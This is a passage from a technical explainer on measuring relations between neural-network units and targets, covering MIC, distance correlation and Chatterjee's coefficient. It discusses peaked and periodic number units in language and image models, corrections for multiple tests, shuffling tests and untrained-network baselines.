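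The snow detector's MIC of 0.08 is easiest to derive for a unit that is active on every image of a 1% class and silent on all others. Only two combinations occur. In 1% of cases the unit is active and the class is present, and in 99% the unit is silent and the class is absent. If the two were unrelated, these combinations would have shares of 0.01 × 0.01 and 0.99 × 0.99. The mutual information is

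I = 0.01 × log₂ [0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01)] + 0.99 × log₂ [0.99 / (0.99 × 0.99)] = 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.081 bits

A two-by-two grid captures all of this, and its normalizing factor is log₂ 2 = 1, so the MIC is 0.081. More rows or columns would be empty and add no information.

The same calculation gives the highest possible MIC for other classes:

| Share of inputs in the class | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
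| MIC of a perfect detector | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

As with Spearman correlation, a poor detector of a common feature can score higher than a perfect detector of a rare one. Suppose half the images show an outdoor scene, and a unit is active on two-thirds of these and one-third of the others. Its MIC is 0.082, slightly higher than that of the perfect detector of the 1% class.

The evidence for a relation can be strong even when its MIC is low. If a class contains 10 of 1,000 images and a unit is active on exactly those 10, the probability of this match occurring by chance is about 1 in 2.6 × 10²³. Balancing the sample so that half the images belong to the class would raise the MIC to 1, but the score would then describe the balanced sample, not the original data.

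### Alternatives to MIC

The nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information avoids grids. For each input, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the scatter plot, then counts how many inputs are within that distance on each axis separately. If the variables are related, many of the inputs with similar predictions will also have similar activations. The analyst has to choose k; smaller values give noisier estimates, and larger ones blur fine detail. The estimator also assumes continuous variables, and a ReLU unit's exact zeros violate that assumption. In Kinney and Atwal's simulations, it was about 600 times faster than the original MIC program.

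Distance correlation measures whether inputs with widely different predictions also have widely different activations. A program computes the distance between every pair of predictions, subtracts the row average and the column average in the table of distances, and adds the overall average. It does the same for the activations. It then multiplies corresponding entries in the two tables, averages the products, and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Unit B scores only 0.5, because its activation is the same at the lowest and highest predictions even though they are far apart. The basic method needs about 50 million distances per variable for 10,000 inputs, although faster algorithms exist when each variable is a single number.

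Sourav Chatterjee introduced another option in *A new coefficient of correlation*. The analyst sorts the n inputs by prediction and ranks their activations. If rᵢ is the rank of the i-th input's activation and there are no ties, the coefficient is

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1)

When the activation follows a smooth curve, inputs with neighbouring predictions have similar ranks, so the sum is small and ξ is close to 1. When the variables are unrelated, neighbouring ranks differ by about n/3 on average, which makes ξ close to 0. For unit A on eleven inputs, neighbouring ranks always differ by one, so ξ = 1 − 3 × 10 / 120 = 0.75. With 1,001 inputs, ξ is 0.997.

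The next table gives each measure's value with many inputs and no noise. Units A and B have evenly spread predictions.

| Measure | Unit A (rises) | Unit B (rises and falls) | Perfect detector of a 1% class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIC | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Mutual information | unlimited | unlimited | 0.08 bits |
| Distance correlation | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, sorting by target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
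| Chatterjee's ξ, sorting by activation | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Chatterjee's coefficient is the only one of these measures that depends on direction. Sorting by prediction tests whether the prediction determines the activation, and sorting by activation tests whether an observer could recover the prediction from the activation. For unit B, the coefficient is 1 when sorted by prediction but 0.25 when sorted by activation, because the activation doesn't uniquely determine the prediction. The MIC score doesn't show this ambiguity.

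For a rare class, the direction matters a lot if activations vary among images with the same label. The snow detector from earlier has random activations between 0 and 1 on images without snow. Sorting its inputs by activation gives a ξ of about 1, because the activation determines the label, but sorting by label gives only about 0.02.

Chatterjee's coefficient also handles rapid oscillation better than MIC. For the unit that rises and falls 50 times, it is about 0.85 with 2,000 inputs, whereas MIC is about 0.46 because of its cell limit. Computing it takes little more than two sorts. When activation and prediction are unrelated, it stays within about 0.04 of zero in 95% of samples of 1,000 inputs. Its main weakness is low power to detect smooth relations with few oscillations, for which distance correlation is a better choice.

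Computing MIC is now faster than it was with the original program. Reshef and colleagues estimate that computing MICe for every pair among 1,000 variables, with 5,000 inputs, would take 8.1 minutes on a cluster of 100 machines. That is about 0.1 seconds per pair on one machine, or under seven minutes for a layer of 4,096 units and one target.

### Distance correlation in forecasting networks

Distance correlation can also compare a whole layer with a target, because the distance between two inputs can combine the activations of many units. Salazar and Banerjee (2023), in *A Distance Correlation-Based Approach to Characterize the Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used it on recurrent networks that forecast the next value of a series from the previous 20. These networks read the values one at a time and update the same 64 hidden units after each. Salazar and Banerjee treated the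 activations after each step as a layer, computed the distance correlation between each layer and the true next value, and averaged the results over 50 trained networks for each type of series.

In one artificial series, each value depended on the value just before it. The distance correlation peaked at 0.927 at the last step, and the forecasts were accurate. In another series, each value depended on the one 20 steps earlier. The distance correlation was 0.964 when the network had just processed the relevant value, but it fell to 0.356 by the last step. The mean squared error was 1.28, whereas always predicting the average would have given an error of about 1, the variance of the series.

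Salazar and Banerjee interpret such declines as a loss of information between steps. That is plausible for the second series, but the distance correlation alone doesn't establish it. When values depended on the values five steps earlier, the distance correlation at the last step was 0.436, but the mean squared error was 0.10, so the forecasts captured about 90% of the variance. The network computes its forecast from the same 64 activations, so they must have contained most of the relevant information. Distances between activation patterns reflect everything the units respond to, including the other values in the series, which can mask a strong relation with the target.

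Distance correlation can also be too high, because in finite samples it is above zero even for unrelated data. For daily returns of the NASDAQ stock index, the networks forecast poorly and the distance correlation was about 0.11 at the last step. Repeating the calculation with the true values shuffled would show whether 0.11 is more than chance would produce.

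## Units with peaked or periodic responses

Unit B, whose activation peaks in the middle of the range, is an invented example, but real networks contain many units like it, as well as units whose activation rises and falls at regular intervals. Rank and linear correlations tend to miss both kinds, while MIC can give a unit a perfect score even when it is impossible to determine the target from its activation.

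### Why a peak can be useful

A hidden unit affects the output through the weighted sums that the next layer computes, so its most useful tuning curve depends on what those sums have to produce. Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, analyzed this dependence for nerve cells. In the model, a few sensory neurons respond to 50 possible stimuli, and a larger number of downstream neurons each take a weighted sum of the sensory firing rates. Each downstream neuron has a target function, the response it should give to each stimulus. Salinas searched for the sensory tuning curves that minimized the error between the sums and these targets, given the best possible weights and some noise.

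The best tuning curves had a single peak when the targets went up and down across the range, and were monotonic when each target only rose or only fell. Targets that varied freely in the middle of the range but predictably at its ends produced a mixture of the two shapes. Changing how often each stimulus occurred could shift and narrow the peaks, but never produced monotonic curves on its own.

The same reasoning applies to a hidden layer. A network that sorts numbers into "close to 5" and "far from 5" needs an output that peaks at 5, and one unit with a peak there can produce it. Two rising ReLU units can also produce it, because max(0, t) − 2 × max(0, t − 5) equals t from 0 to 5 and 10 − t above 5, which is the curve of unit B. A network that only classifies numbers as large or not large needs just one rising unit.

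Salinas also points out that many sets of tuning curves work equally well if nothing limits the weights or the firing rates. Mixing the curves doesn't hurt performance as long as the downstream weights can undo the mixing. A peaked unit may therefore suit the network's computation without being necessary for it.

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found a similar link between shape and function in networks that learn from rewards. Their agents had 128 recurrent units, which carry activity from one moment to the next. Some agents learned to judge which of two stimuli lasted longer, and others learned to remember a stimulus during a delay. Lin and colleagues called a unit a ramping cell if its average activity had a linear correlation of at least 0.9 with elapsed time. They called it a time cell if its activity carried more information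 about elapsed time than 99% of shuffled versions of that activity. Many time cells peaked at a particular moment.

Both types appeared in both tasks, with more ramping cells where the agent had to judge durations. The team then gave some agents separate pathways for estimating future reward and for choosing actions. In these agents, ramping cells appeared in the reward pathway. Units in the action pathway oscillated, and almost none ramped. This fits Salinas's account, because the estimated value of a reward rises steadily as the reward gets closer.

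In untrained networks, however, nearly every unit qualified as a time cell and none as a ramping cell. A unit can pass the information test if its activity changes over time in any repeatable way, which happens in recurrent networks even before training. Finding time cells is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to keep time.

### Number units in 17 language models

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Yuqi Wu, Shengming Zhao and Jie Chen, August 2026) includes the most extensive search for peaked units in language models. The audit covers 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Each model read the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40, and the team compared the activations of units in its feed-forward layers with n.

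They first ranked the units by linear correlation with the number, choosing the best unit on some of the numbers and scoring it on the others. Its correlation on the held-out numbers ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across models. All the top-ranked units were monotonic, so an analyst who stopped here would have concluded that language models represent numbers only with rising and falling units.

Ranking units by linear correlation made that result almost inevitable. A unit whose activation follows a perfect parabola with its peak at 18 has a linear correlation of only −0.44 with the numbers 1 to 40, so a noisy monotonic unit easily outranks it. Some peaked units can still rank highly, because a perfect parabola that peaks at 32 has a correlation of 0.91 and counts as peaked by Wu, Zhao and Chen's definition. Their statement that linear ranking excludes peaked units by construction is therefore slightly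 too strong.

They then ranked the units by how well a quadratic curve predicted the activations on held-out numbers, and examined the top 30 in each model. A unit counted as peaked if the quadratic curve explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line and had its maximum between 5 and 36:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Peaked units among the top 30 | Correlation between digit and word curves |
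|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 17%, 20%, 23%, 43% | 0.64, 0.64, 0.65, 0.69 |
| Phi | 3.8, 14 | 13%, 27% | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Mistral | 8, 24 | 17%, 40% | 0.60, 0.70 |
| Gemma | 9, 27 | 23%, 0% | 0.69, 0.51 |
| Qwen | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32, 72 | 10%, 3%, then 0% in the other five | 0.55, 0.45, 0.46, 0.38, 0.01, 0.36, 0.64 |

With 30 units per model, 3% is one unit and 43% is thirteen, so small differences between models mean little. Most Qwen models had no peaked units in their top 30 because their monotonic units fit better. Among all well-tuned units, every model had hundreds or thousands of peaked ones.

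A unit that responds to "17" might recognise only the digits, not the quantity. The team therefore repeated the test with numbers written as words, such as "seventeen", and correlated each peaked unit's two tuning curves (last column). In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random units. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B peaks near 18 in both formats, and its two curves correlate at 0.96. The peaked units in these models therefore seem to respond at least partly to magnitude. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where most of the correlations are no higher than 0.55.

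The share of peaked units depends on the cutoffs, as Wu, Zhao and Chen acknowledge, and the definition can both miss peaked units and include units without a peak. A perfect parabola passes only if its peak is between 9 and 32, because a straight line fits the others too well. Narrow peaks are even more likely to be missed. A unit that is active only on the numbers 19 to 22 detects them perfectly, but a quadratic curve explains just 14% of its variance, so it would probably never reach the top 30. A unit that rises up to 20 and then stays level would count as peaked, although its activations never fall. The best quadratic fit to them bends down after about 31 and explains 20 percentage points more variance than a straight line. Plotting the top 30 units would reveal units like this.

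The audit also includes a theoretical argument for monotonic responses. Suppose a model had to represent every number n by its position φ(n) on a single line, with the same amount of noise everywhere, and training rewarded it for telling common numbers apart. The best code would then give each number space on the line in proportion to its frequency p(n), so φ′(n) ∝ p(n). If frequency falls as 1/n, position grows with log n. The position always increases, because a code that turned back would put two numbers in the same place. But the argument assumes a single line, whereas a layer has thousands of units, so individual units can peak without any two numbers having the same overall pattern of activations.

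### Number units in image networks

Nasr and colleagues tested their object-recognition network on 336 images of 1 to 30 dots, in three sets that controlled for features such as dot size, total area and density. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activation differed significantly between numbers but not between sets. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer of the network's feature extractor, 3,601 (9.6%) were number-selective, while only 0.5% had activations that rose or fell steadily with number.

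Many of these units had off-centre peaks that were steeper on the side of smaller numbers. The curves became more symmetric on a logarithmic scale. About a third of the units responded most to 1 or 30, the two ends of the tested range. A peak at either end looks much like a monotonic curve, so fewer than 9.6% of units had a clear interior peak.

Zhang and Wu (2020) replied in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* by repeating the test with more images. With 20 images per combination of number and set instead of 7, only about 2% of units qualified as number-selective, and with 80 none did. With 7 images, 12.8% of units in an untrained network were number-selective, more than in the trained one. They conclude that the number units were a product of the small sample.

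The untrained network is a serious problem for the claim that number units result from learning to recognise objects. The disappearance of the units is less damaging than it looks. The test requires that the image set have no significant effect, but with enough images even a tiny effect of dot size becomes significant, so a unit strongly tuned to number would fail if it was also slightly sensitive to size. The larger samples show that the units are not perfectly independent of such features, but they don't show that the units lack a peak. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count dots, about 60% of the units still passed the stricter test at 100 images per combination.

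Peaks can arise without training because a random network already contains units that rise and units that fall with the number of dots. *Visual Number Sense in Untrained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) traces the peaked units in an untrained network to combinations of the two. For example, subtracting a falling unit, max(0, 5 − t), and a rising unit, max(0, t − 5), from 5 gives unit B. However, Nasr and colleagues found that removing the few clearly monotonic units from the trained network left the peaked ones almost unchanged. Units that rise or fall only roughly may have been enough to produce the peaks.

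Later work confirms that the number of peaked units is a poor measure of what a network has learned. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 7.7% of the units in a layer were number-selective before training on photographs and 5.7% were afterward, though training made the peaks sharper. The untrained and trained networks could both tell which of two images had more dots about 85% of the time. The trained network did better only on the harder task of choosing the image with the higher proportion of white dots when the other image had more white dots in total. It was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the untrained network.

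When a network learns to count, its existing number-selective units may change their preferred number or lose their selectivity. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, trained an object-recognition network to report how many dots, from one to nine, an image contained. It reached 99.6% accuracy, but in its last processing layer, only 2.9% of the units that were number-selective before this training kept the same preferred number.

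### Units that repeat

Some units have many peaks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B adds two numbers from 1 to 100. It identifies 28 units in layer 18 whose average activation repeats as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Setting all 28 to zero lowered the model's addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. The same units are active when the model works out which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

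These periods suit decimal numbers, whose last digit repeats every ten and whose parity repeats every two. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three language models represent a number as a position on a line and on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built on this kind of repeating pattern can decode numbers from the layers of six models.

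A repeating response does not by itself show that a network calculates with it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the same periods appear in how often each number occurs in the training text, and that only some of the models that learn these periods encode remainders cleanly. The drop in Llama's accuracy is much stronger evidence of such use.

The methods that found peaked number units would probably miss periodic ones. Over the numbers 1 to 40, a quadratic curve explains less than 5% of the variance of a wave with period 10. MIC can also understate a periodic relationship, such as that of an ideal unit that is active on odd sums and silent on even ones. The 10,000 additions have 199 different sums, so a grid with two rows would need 199 columns to separate odd from even, but the default cell limit allows only 125. The best allowed grid isolates the most common sums and groups the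 rest together, which gives a score of about 0.85. On a random sample of 1,000 additions, the score would be roughly 0.3.

### The same shapes under each measure

The next table compares five response shapes, each made of straight lines between turning points. It assumes many inputs, no noise and predictions spread evenly from 0 to 10. The last column gives the share of inputs for which someone who saw only the activation and guessed the most likely prediction would be exactly right.

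| Response | Plot with ten bins of prediction | Spearman | MIC | Predictions recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising throughout | Steady rise | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Saturating: rises up to 5, then level | Rise, then plateau | 0.94 | 1 | 50% |
| Centred peak at 5 | Rise and equal fall | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Off-centre peak at 8, back to zero at 10 | Long rise, short fall | 0.60 | 1 | 80% |
| Periodic: peaks at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | Flat | 0 | 1 | 10% |

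For the saturating unit, Spearman correlation is slightly below 1 because half the inputs have the same activation and share a rank. MIC is 1 because a grid can put those inputs in one row and the rest in another. Both scores are high even though the unit has the same activation for predictions of 6 and 9, which is clear from the plateau in the plot. A longer plateau would lower both scores, as a long run of zeros does.

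A centred peak has a Spearman correlation of zero because its rise and fall cancel, but an off-centre peak has a nonzero correlation. If the curve starts and ends at zero and peaks at a fraction c of the way along the range, then ρ = 2c − 1. A peak 80% of the way along gives 0.60 and one 90% of the way along gives 0.80, so in a list of scores such a unit looks like a noisy rising one. MIC is 1 wherever the peak is, because the grid lines can move with it.

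The binned plot misses only the periodic unit. Each of the ten bins covers exactly one rise or one fall, so every bin averages half the maximum. Twenty bins show all five peaks. MIC also detects them, but it needs a grid of two rows and eleven columns, which the default cell limit allows only with at least 173 inputs. With 100 inputs, the MIC score is about 0.55.

### Two predictions for one activation

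All five units in the table have a MIC of 1, but the share of predictions that can be recovered from their activations ranges from 10% to 100%. A curve that rises smoothly to a peak and falls again passes through every activation just below the peak twice, once on each side. An observer who sees one of these activations can narrow the prediction down to two values but can't tell which is right.

The off-centre unit is at half its maximum when the prediction is 4 and again when it is 9. Always choosing the lower prediction for a given activation is right 80% of the time, because the activation falls four times as fast as it rises and so four-fifths of the inputs are on the rising side. With a centred peak, the two predictions are equally likely. With the periodic unit, there are ten possible predictions for each activation.

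MIC does not penalise this ambiguity, because it can be 1 even when one variable determines the other but not the reverse. To test whether the target can be read from a unit, an analyst has to predict the target from the activation and measure the error on new inputs.

A second unit with a different peak can usually distinguish between two predictions that give the first unit the same activation. Suppose unit B has an activation of 3, so the prediction is either 3 or 7. If the off-centre unit's activation equals the prediction up to 8, then falls to 0 at 10, it will be 3 in the first case and 7 in the second. Together, the two units identify every prediction except 0 and 10, where both activations are 0. In practice, noise blurs these differences, and more units help. Nasr and colleagues trained a small network to judge from the 3,601 number-selective units whether two images had the same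 number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Periodic units can be combined in a similar way. Two units that have the same period but peak at different points in the cycle can together give the position within the cycle, and units with other periods then narrow down the number. For example, if a sum is even and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, its last digit must be 2. Feucht and colleagues observed this in Llama when they asked for the time four hours after 18:00. The units with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each indicated the correct remainder for 22. When they silenced only the two units with period 2, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from 22 to 21 and 23.

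## Choosing a unit from thousands without being fooled by chance

To find a unit that matches a target, an analyst usually scores every unit in a layer and examines the highest-scoring one. Among thousands of unrelated units, a few will match the target well by chance, and the search selects those. This happens with any measure, including Pearson, Spearman and MIC. The highest score likely to arise by chance depends mostly on the number of inputs.

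### The best of many unrelated units

Suppose no unit in a layer is related to the target. Over n inputs, each unit's Pearson or Spearman correlation with the target still varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.07 for 200 inputs. The distribution is close to normal, so the probability that one unit's correlation exceeds a positive value c is at most about exp(−nc²/2), and the probability that it falls below −c is the same.

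With N units, there are 2N ways to get a correlation beyond c in one direction or the other. The expected number of such correlations is therefore at most about 2N × exp(−nc²/2). Setting this to 1 and solving for c gives the approximate size of the largest correlation:

c = √(2 ln(2N) / n)

For 10,000 units, ln(20,000) is 9.9. With 200 inputs, c is √(19.8 / 200) ≈ 0.31, and with 10,000 inputs it is about 0.04. The table gives c for other searches:

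| | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 units | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 units | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The formula's estimate is slightly too high, because exp(−nc²/2) overstates the tails of a bell curve. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, give a more accurate result for large N: n times the square of the largest correlation is close to 2 ln N − ln ln N. For 10,000 units and 200 inputs, this gives a largest correlation of 0.28, and only about 6% of searches would exceed 0.31. With very few inputs, the bell curve is a poor approximation. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of one squared correlation between unrelated bell-shaped variables, which is a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2. It also notes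 that the largest correlation can get close to 1 if the number of variables keeps growing while n stays fixed.

Combining several selected units makes the problem worse. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows that the best combination of four unrelated variables can have a very high correlation with the target. Fan and colleagues give a real example with 47,292 measurements of gene activity in each of 90 people. A standard selection method chose 25 of these to predict the activity of one gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. Even if all 47,292 measurements were unrelated to the target, the best one would typically explain about 19% of the variance in 90 people. If each further choice explained 19% of what was left, 25 choices would leave less than 1% unexplained, for a correlation above 0.99. So 0.92 is not good evidence that the 25 genes are related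 to the target.

### Related units and related inputs

Units in the same layer often have similar activations, which leaves fewer independent chances for a large correlation to arise by luck. If 10,000 units consisted of 100 groups of 100 identical units, the largest correlation on 200 inputs would be about 0.23 instead of 0.31. Less extreme similarity matters less, because N enters the formula only through its logarithm. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 unrelated variables, then repeated the simulation with correlations of 0.8 among half of them. The distribution of the largest correlation changed little.

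Related inputs are a bigger problem because they can make chance correlations much larger. Suppose 10,000 words come from 200 documents, and both the target and the activations are nearly constant within a document. The data then contain only about 200 independent observations, so the best unit unrelated to the target will reach a correlation of about 0.31, while the formula with n = 10,000 gives 0.04.

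Many studies had reported that cells in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, encode the reward an animal expects from an action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that the standard test for such cells can badly mislead physiologists, because both the expected reward and a cell's firing rate change slowly over an experiment. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated cells whose firing rates drifted at random and paired them with expected rewards from a separate simulation. The test classified 42% of these cells as encoding the expected reward of one action, when about 10% should have passed by chance. It classified 36% of cells recorded from a monkey's motor cortex in an unrelated experiment the same way.

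Doubling the length of the simulated experiment didn't help. The test treats every trial as independent, so its threshold falls as trials accumulate, while the slow drift continues to produce large correlations. A better test checks whether a cell's activity correlates more strongly with the expected rewards from its own session than with those from other sessions. In recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, 3.6% of cells passed this test, compared with 32% for the standard test. The stricter test also misses more of the cells that do encode expected reward. In simulations, it detected 29% of them, compared with 42% for the standard test. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* argues that such signals do exist in the brain, but agrees that slow changes in both neural activity and expected reward make them hard to demonstrate.

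The same problem arises in network analysis with consecutive words, video frames or successive states of a recurrent network. The equivalent test pairs activations from one document or video with targets from another.

### Shuffling the target

The formula applies only to correlations, and it assumes independent inputs without extreme values. Shuffling works for any measure, including MIC:

1. Score every unit against the real target and note the highest score.
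2. Shuffle the target values among the inputs, score every unit again, and record only the highest score.
3. Repeat the second step about 1,000 times.
4. Accept the best unit if its real score is higher than 95% of the recorded maxima.

Shuffling breaks any link between the activations and the target but keeps the similarities between units. If the inputs are related, the analyst should shuffle whole documents or sessions, because shuffling single inputs would also break up the slow changes within them and set the threshold too low.

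The comparison has to repeat the whole search each time the target is shuffled, because the search produced the correlation of 0.28. Shuffling the target for the winning unit alone is an easy mistake. With 200 inputs, that unit's shuffled correlations would stay between −0.14 and 0.14 about 95% of the time, so a 0.28 found by chance would look highly significant.

Fan and colleagues note that the largest correlation is sensitive to extreme values, a problem that shuffling also addresses. Suppose each of 10,000 units is active on just one of 200 inputs, chosen at random, and the target has an enormous value on one input. About 50 units will be active on that input, and each will have a Pearson correlation near 1 with the target. Under the formula, these correlations would wrongly count as overwhelming evidence. The shuffled maxima would also be near 1, so the shuffling test would correctly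 show that the correlations are consistent with chance.

The main drawback is the computing time for slow measures. Even with MICe, 1,000 shuffles for each of 4,096 units would take almost five days on one machine. If the activations have no ties, MICe has the same null distribution (the scores it gives when the variables are unrelated) for every unit, because it depends only on ranks. About 82,000 shuffles of a single unit are then enough to correct for 4,096 tests, and they take a little over two hours.

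### Correcting for multiple tests

A p-value is the probability that an unrelated unit would score at least as high as the observed unit. If every unit with a p-value below 0.05 is accepted, about 500 of 10,000 unrelated units will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005. With 200 inputs, a unit then needs a correlation of about 0.32 to pass. Shuffling would give nearly the same threshold for independent units, but Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when many units are close copies of each other.

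An analyst who wants a list of promising units can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × k/N, where k is its position in the list and N is the number of tests. All units up to that position pass, and on average no more than about 5% of them should be false positives. With either correction, the analyst has to count every test they ran, even if only one result appears in the paper. Testing 10,000 units against 12 targets with three measures makes 360,000 tests.

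In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for multiple tests, the analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT after replacing its weights with random numbers. The paper correlates combinations of the units in each layer with whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. On 300 sentences, several correlations have p-values below 0.05, though the paper says they would probably not survive a correction.

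### Scoring the chosen unit on new inputs

Even when the best unit is truly related to the target, its score is usually too high. Suppose 100 units each have a true correlation of 0.3 with the target. On 200 inputs, their measured correlations will have a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the highest will be around 0.46 if the errors are independent. This unit would rightly pass a shuffling test, but the test would not correct its score.

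The analyst can avoid this by choosing the unit on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. The correlation will then fall to about 0.3 for a unit with a real relationship and to about 0 for one chosen by luck. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, for example, single-unit selectivity fell from about 6 to about 2 on held-out data. Because the analyst tests only one unit on the second part, the result needs no correction for thousands of tests. The analyst must make every choice on the first part, including the layer, the measure and the number of bins, and must keep related inputs in the same part. However, choosing from half the inputs raises the largest chance correlation by a factor of √2.

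### Comparing with an untrained network

Shuffling and held-out data can show that a relation is real, but not that the network learned it. A unit with random weights computes a fixed function of its input, so it can respond to brightness, word length or anything correlated with them. An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much correlation arises without learning. The analyst should correlate its units' activations with the same target values used for the trained network, even if those values are the trained network's predictions, because an untrained network's own predictions are arbitrary.

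*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* found units selective for faces in untrained networks, and units selective for 39 of 1,000 other object classes. The gap between trained and untrained networks can be larger in language models. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which introduces a Tamil language model, counts units that respond selectively to Tamil script. They make up 14% of active units in each of three trained Gemma 4 models from Google but 2.5% in a Gemma 4 model with random weights, so training accounts for most of them.

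Counting selective units can miss differences in how they respond. Zhang and Wu found more number-selective units in an untrained image network than in a trained one. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* also found many in an untrained network, but most of them responded most strongly to numbers near the ends of the range, and their responses varied more than in a trained network. The tuning curves are therefore worth comparing as well as the number of units.

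*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a formal test. If B untrained networks are also scored, the p-value is (1 + the number that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1). The lowest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 untrained networks and 0.0099 with 100. The paper applies the test to probes that read whole layers of BERT. Probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network. The trained layers can still contain information about sentiment, because the words themselves carry much of it and random layers pass it on.

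Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, used an untrained network as a baseline for single units. Their trained network classified EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes record from the scalp, as left-hand movement, right-hand movement, foot movement or rest. It was right 92.5% of the time, so its predictions nearly matched the true labels.

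For each layer, the team correlated the output of every filter with a label that was 1 for one class and 0 for the others. They calculated the average absolute correlation over all filters and classes, and the highest absolute correlation for each class, averaged over the four classes. They then subtracted the same figures for an untrained network. Correlations with the class rose almost linearly from layer to layer.

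Chance inflates the figure based on the best filter for each class. The untrained network's best filter is also chosen from equally many filters on the same recordings, so the subtraction removes roughly the same amount of inflation. The rise with depth is believable, but it is also expected, because the last layer has to output the class.

Schirrmeister and colleagues measured these correlations to find out whether the filters tracked the strength of brain rhythms such as the alpha band (7 to 13 Hz), which weakens over parts of the brain during hand movements. A filter that recognised hand movements from some other signal would also correlate with the alpha band. The team therefore changed the amplitudes of the input frequencies at random 400 times and recorded how the outputs changed. This showed that the network's outputs depend on the rhythms, but it did not show which filters are responsible.

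### Repeating the search on a second dataset

Held-out inputs from the same source share its peculiarities. If a collection of news articles mentions money mainly in stories about football transfers, a unit for football can look like a unit for money in both the held-out articles and the rest. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a 2021 study of BERT by Bolukbasi and others, in which units that looked interpretable from their strongest inputs in one dataset seemed to do something completely different in another.

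The second dataset should differ from the first in properties that might be confused with the target. Zhang and Wu's counting network was right on 95.6% of new images made the same way as its training images, but on only 64.2% when object sizes varied 50% more. A unit that tracked the true count in the first dataset might likewise fail to track it in a second where object sizes vary more.

### Searching TabPFN for units that encode a diagnosis

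*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) examined TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, for units that respond to a single concept. Knauer and Rodner gave the network records of emergency department visits and four outcomes to predict, such as admission to hospital. They then compared its 2,304 units with the patients' diagnostic codes, using two scores based on mutual information.

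The saliency of a unit for a diagnosis is −ln of the share of units whose mutual information with that diagnosis is at least as high. The top unit always gets ln(2,304) = 7.74, however weak the relation is. Selectivity is the unit's saliency for one diagnosis divided by the sum of its saliencies for all of them. Knauer and Rodner report the pair with the best balance of the two scores for each outcome. The ranks here follow from the saliencies:

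| Outcome | Diagnosis | Saliency | Rank of unit | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital conditions | 6.13 | 5th | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7th | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7th | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 1st | 0.30 | 1.00 |

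Two of the four pairs are significant. Knauer and Rodner derive the null distributions by assuming that an unrelated unit's rank is random for each diagnosis. Saliency then follows an exponential distribution, and selectivity is at least s with probability (1 − s)^(C−1), where C is the number of diagnoses. They multiply the smaller of the two p-values by 2NC to account for the two scores, N units and C diagnoses.

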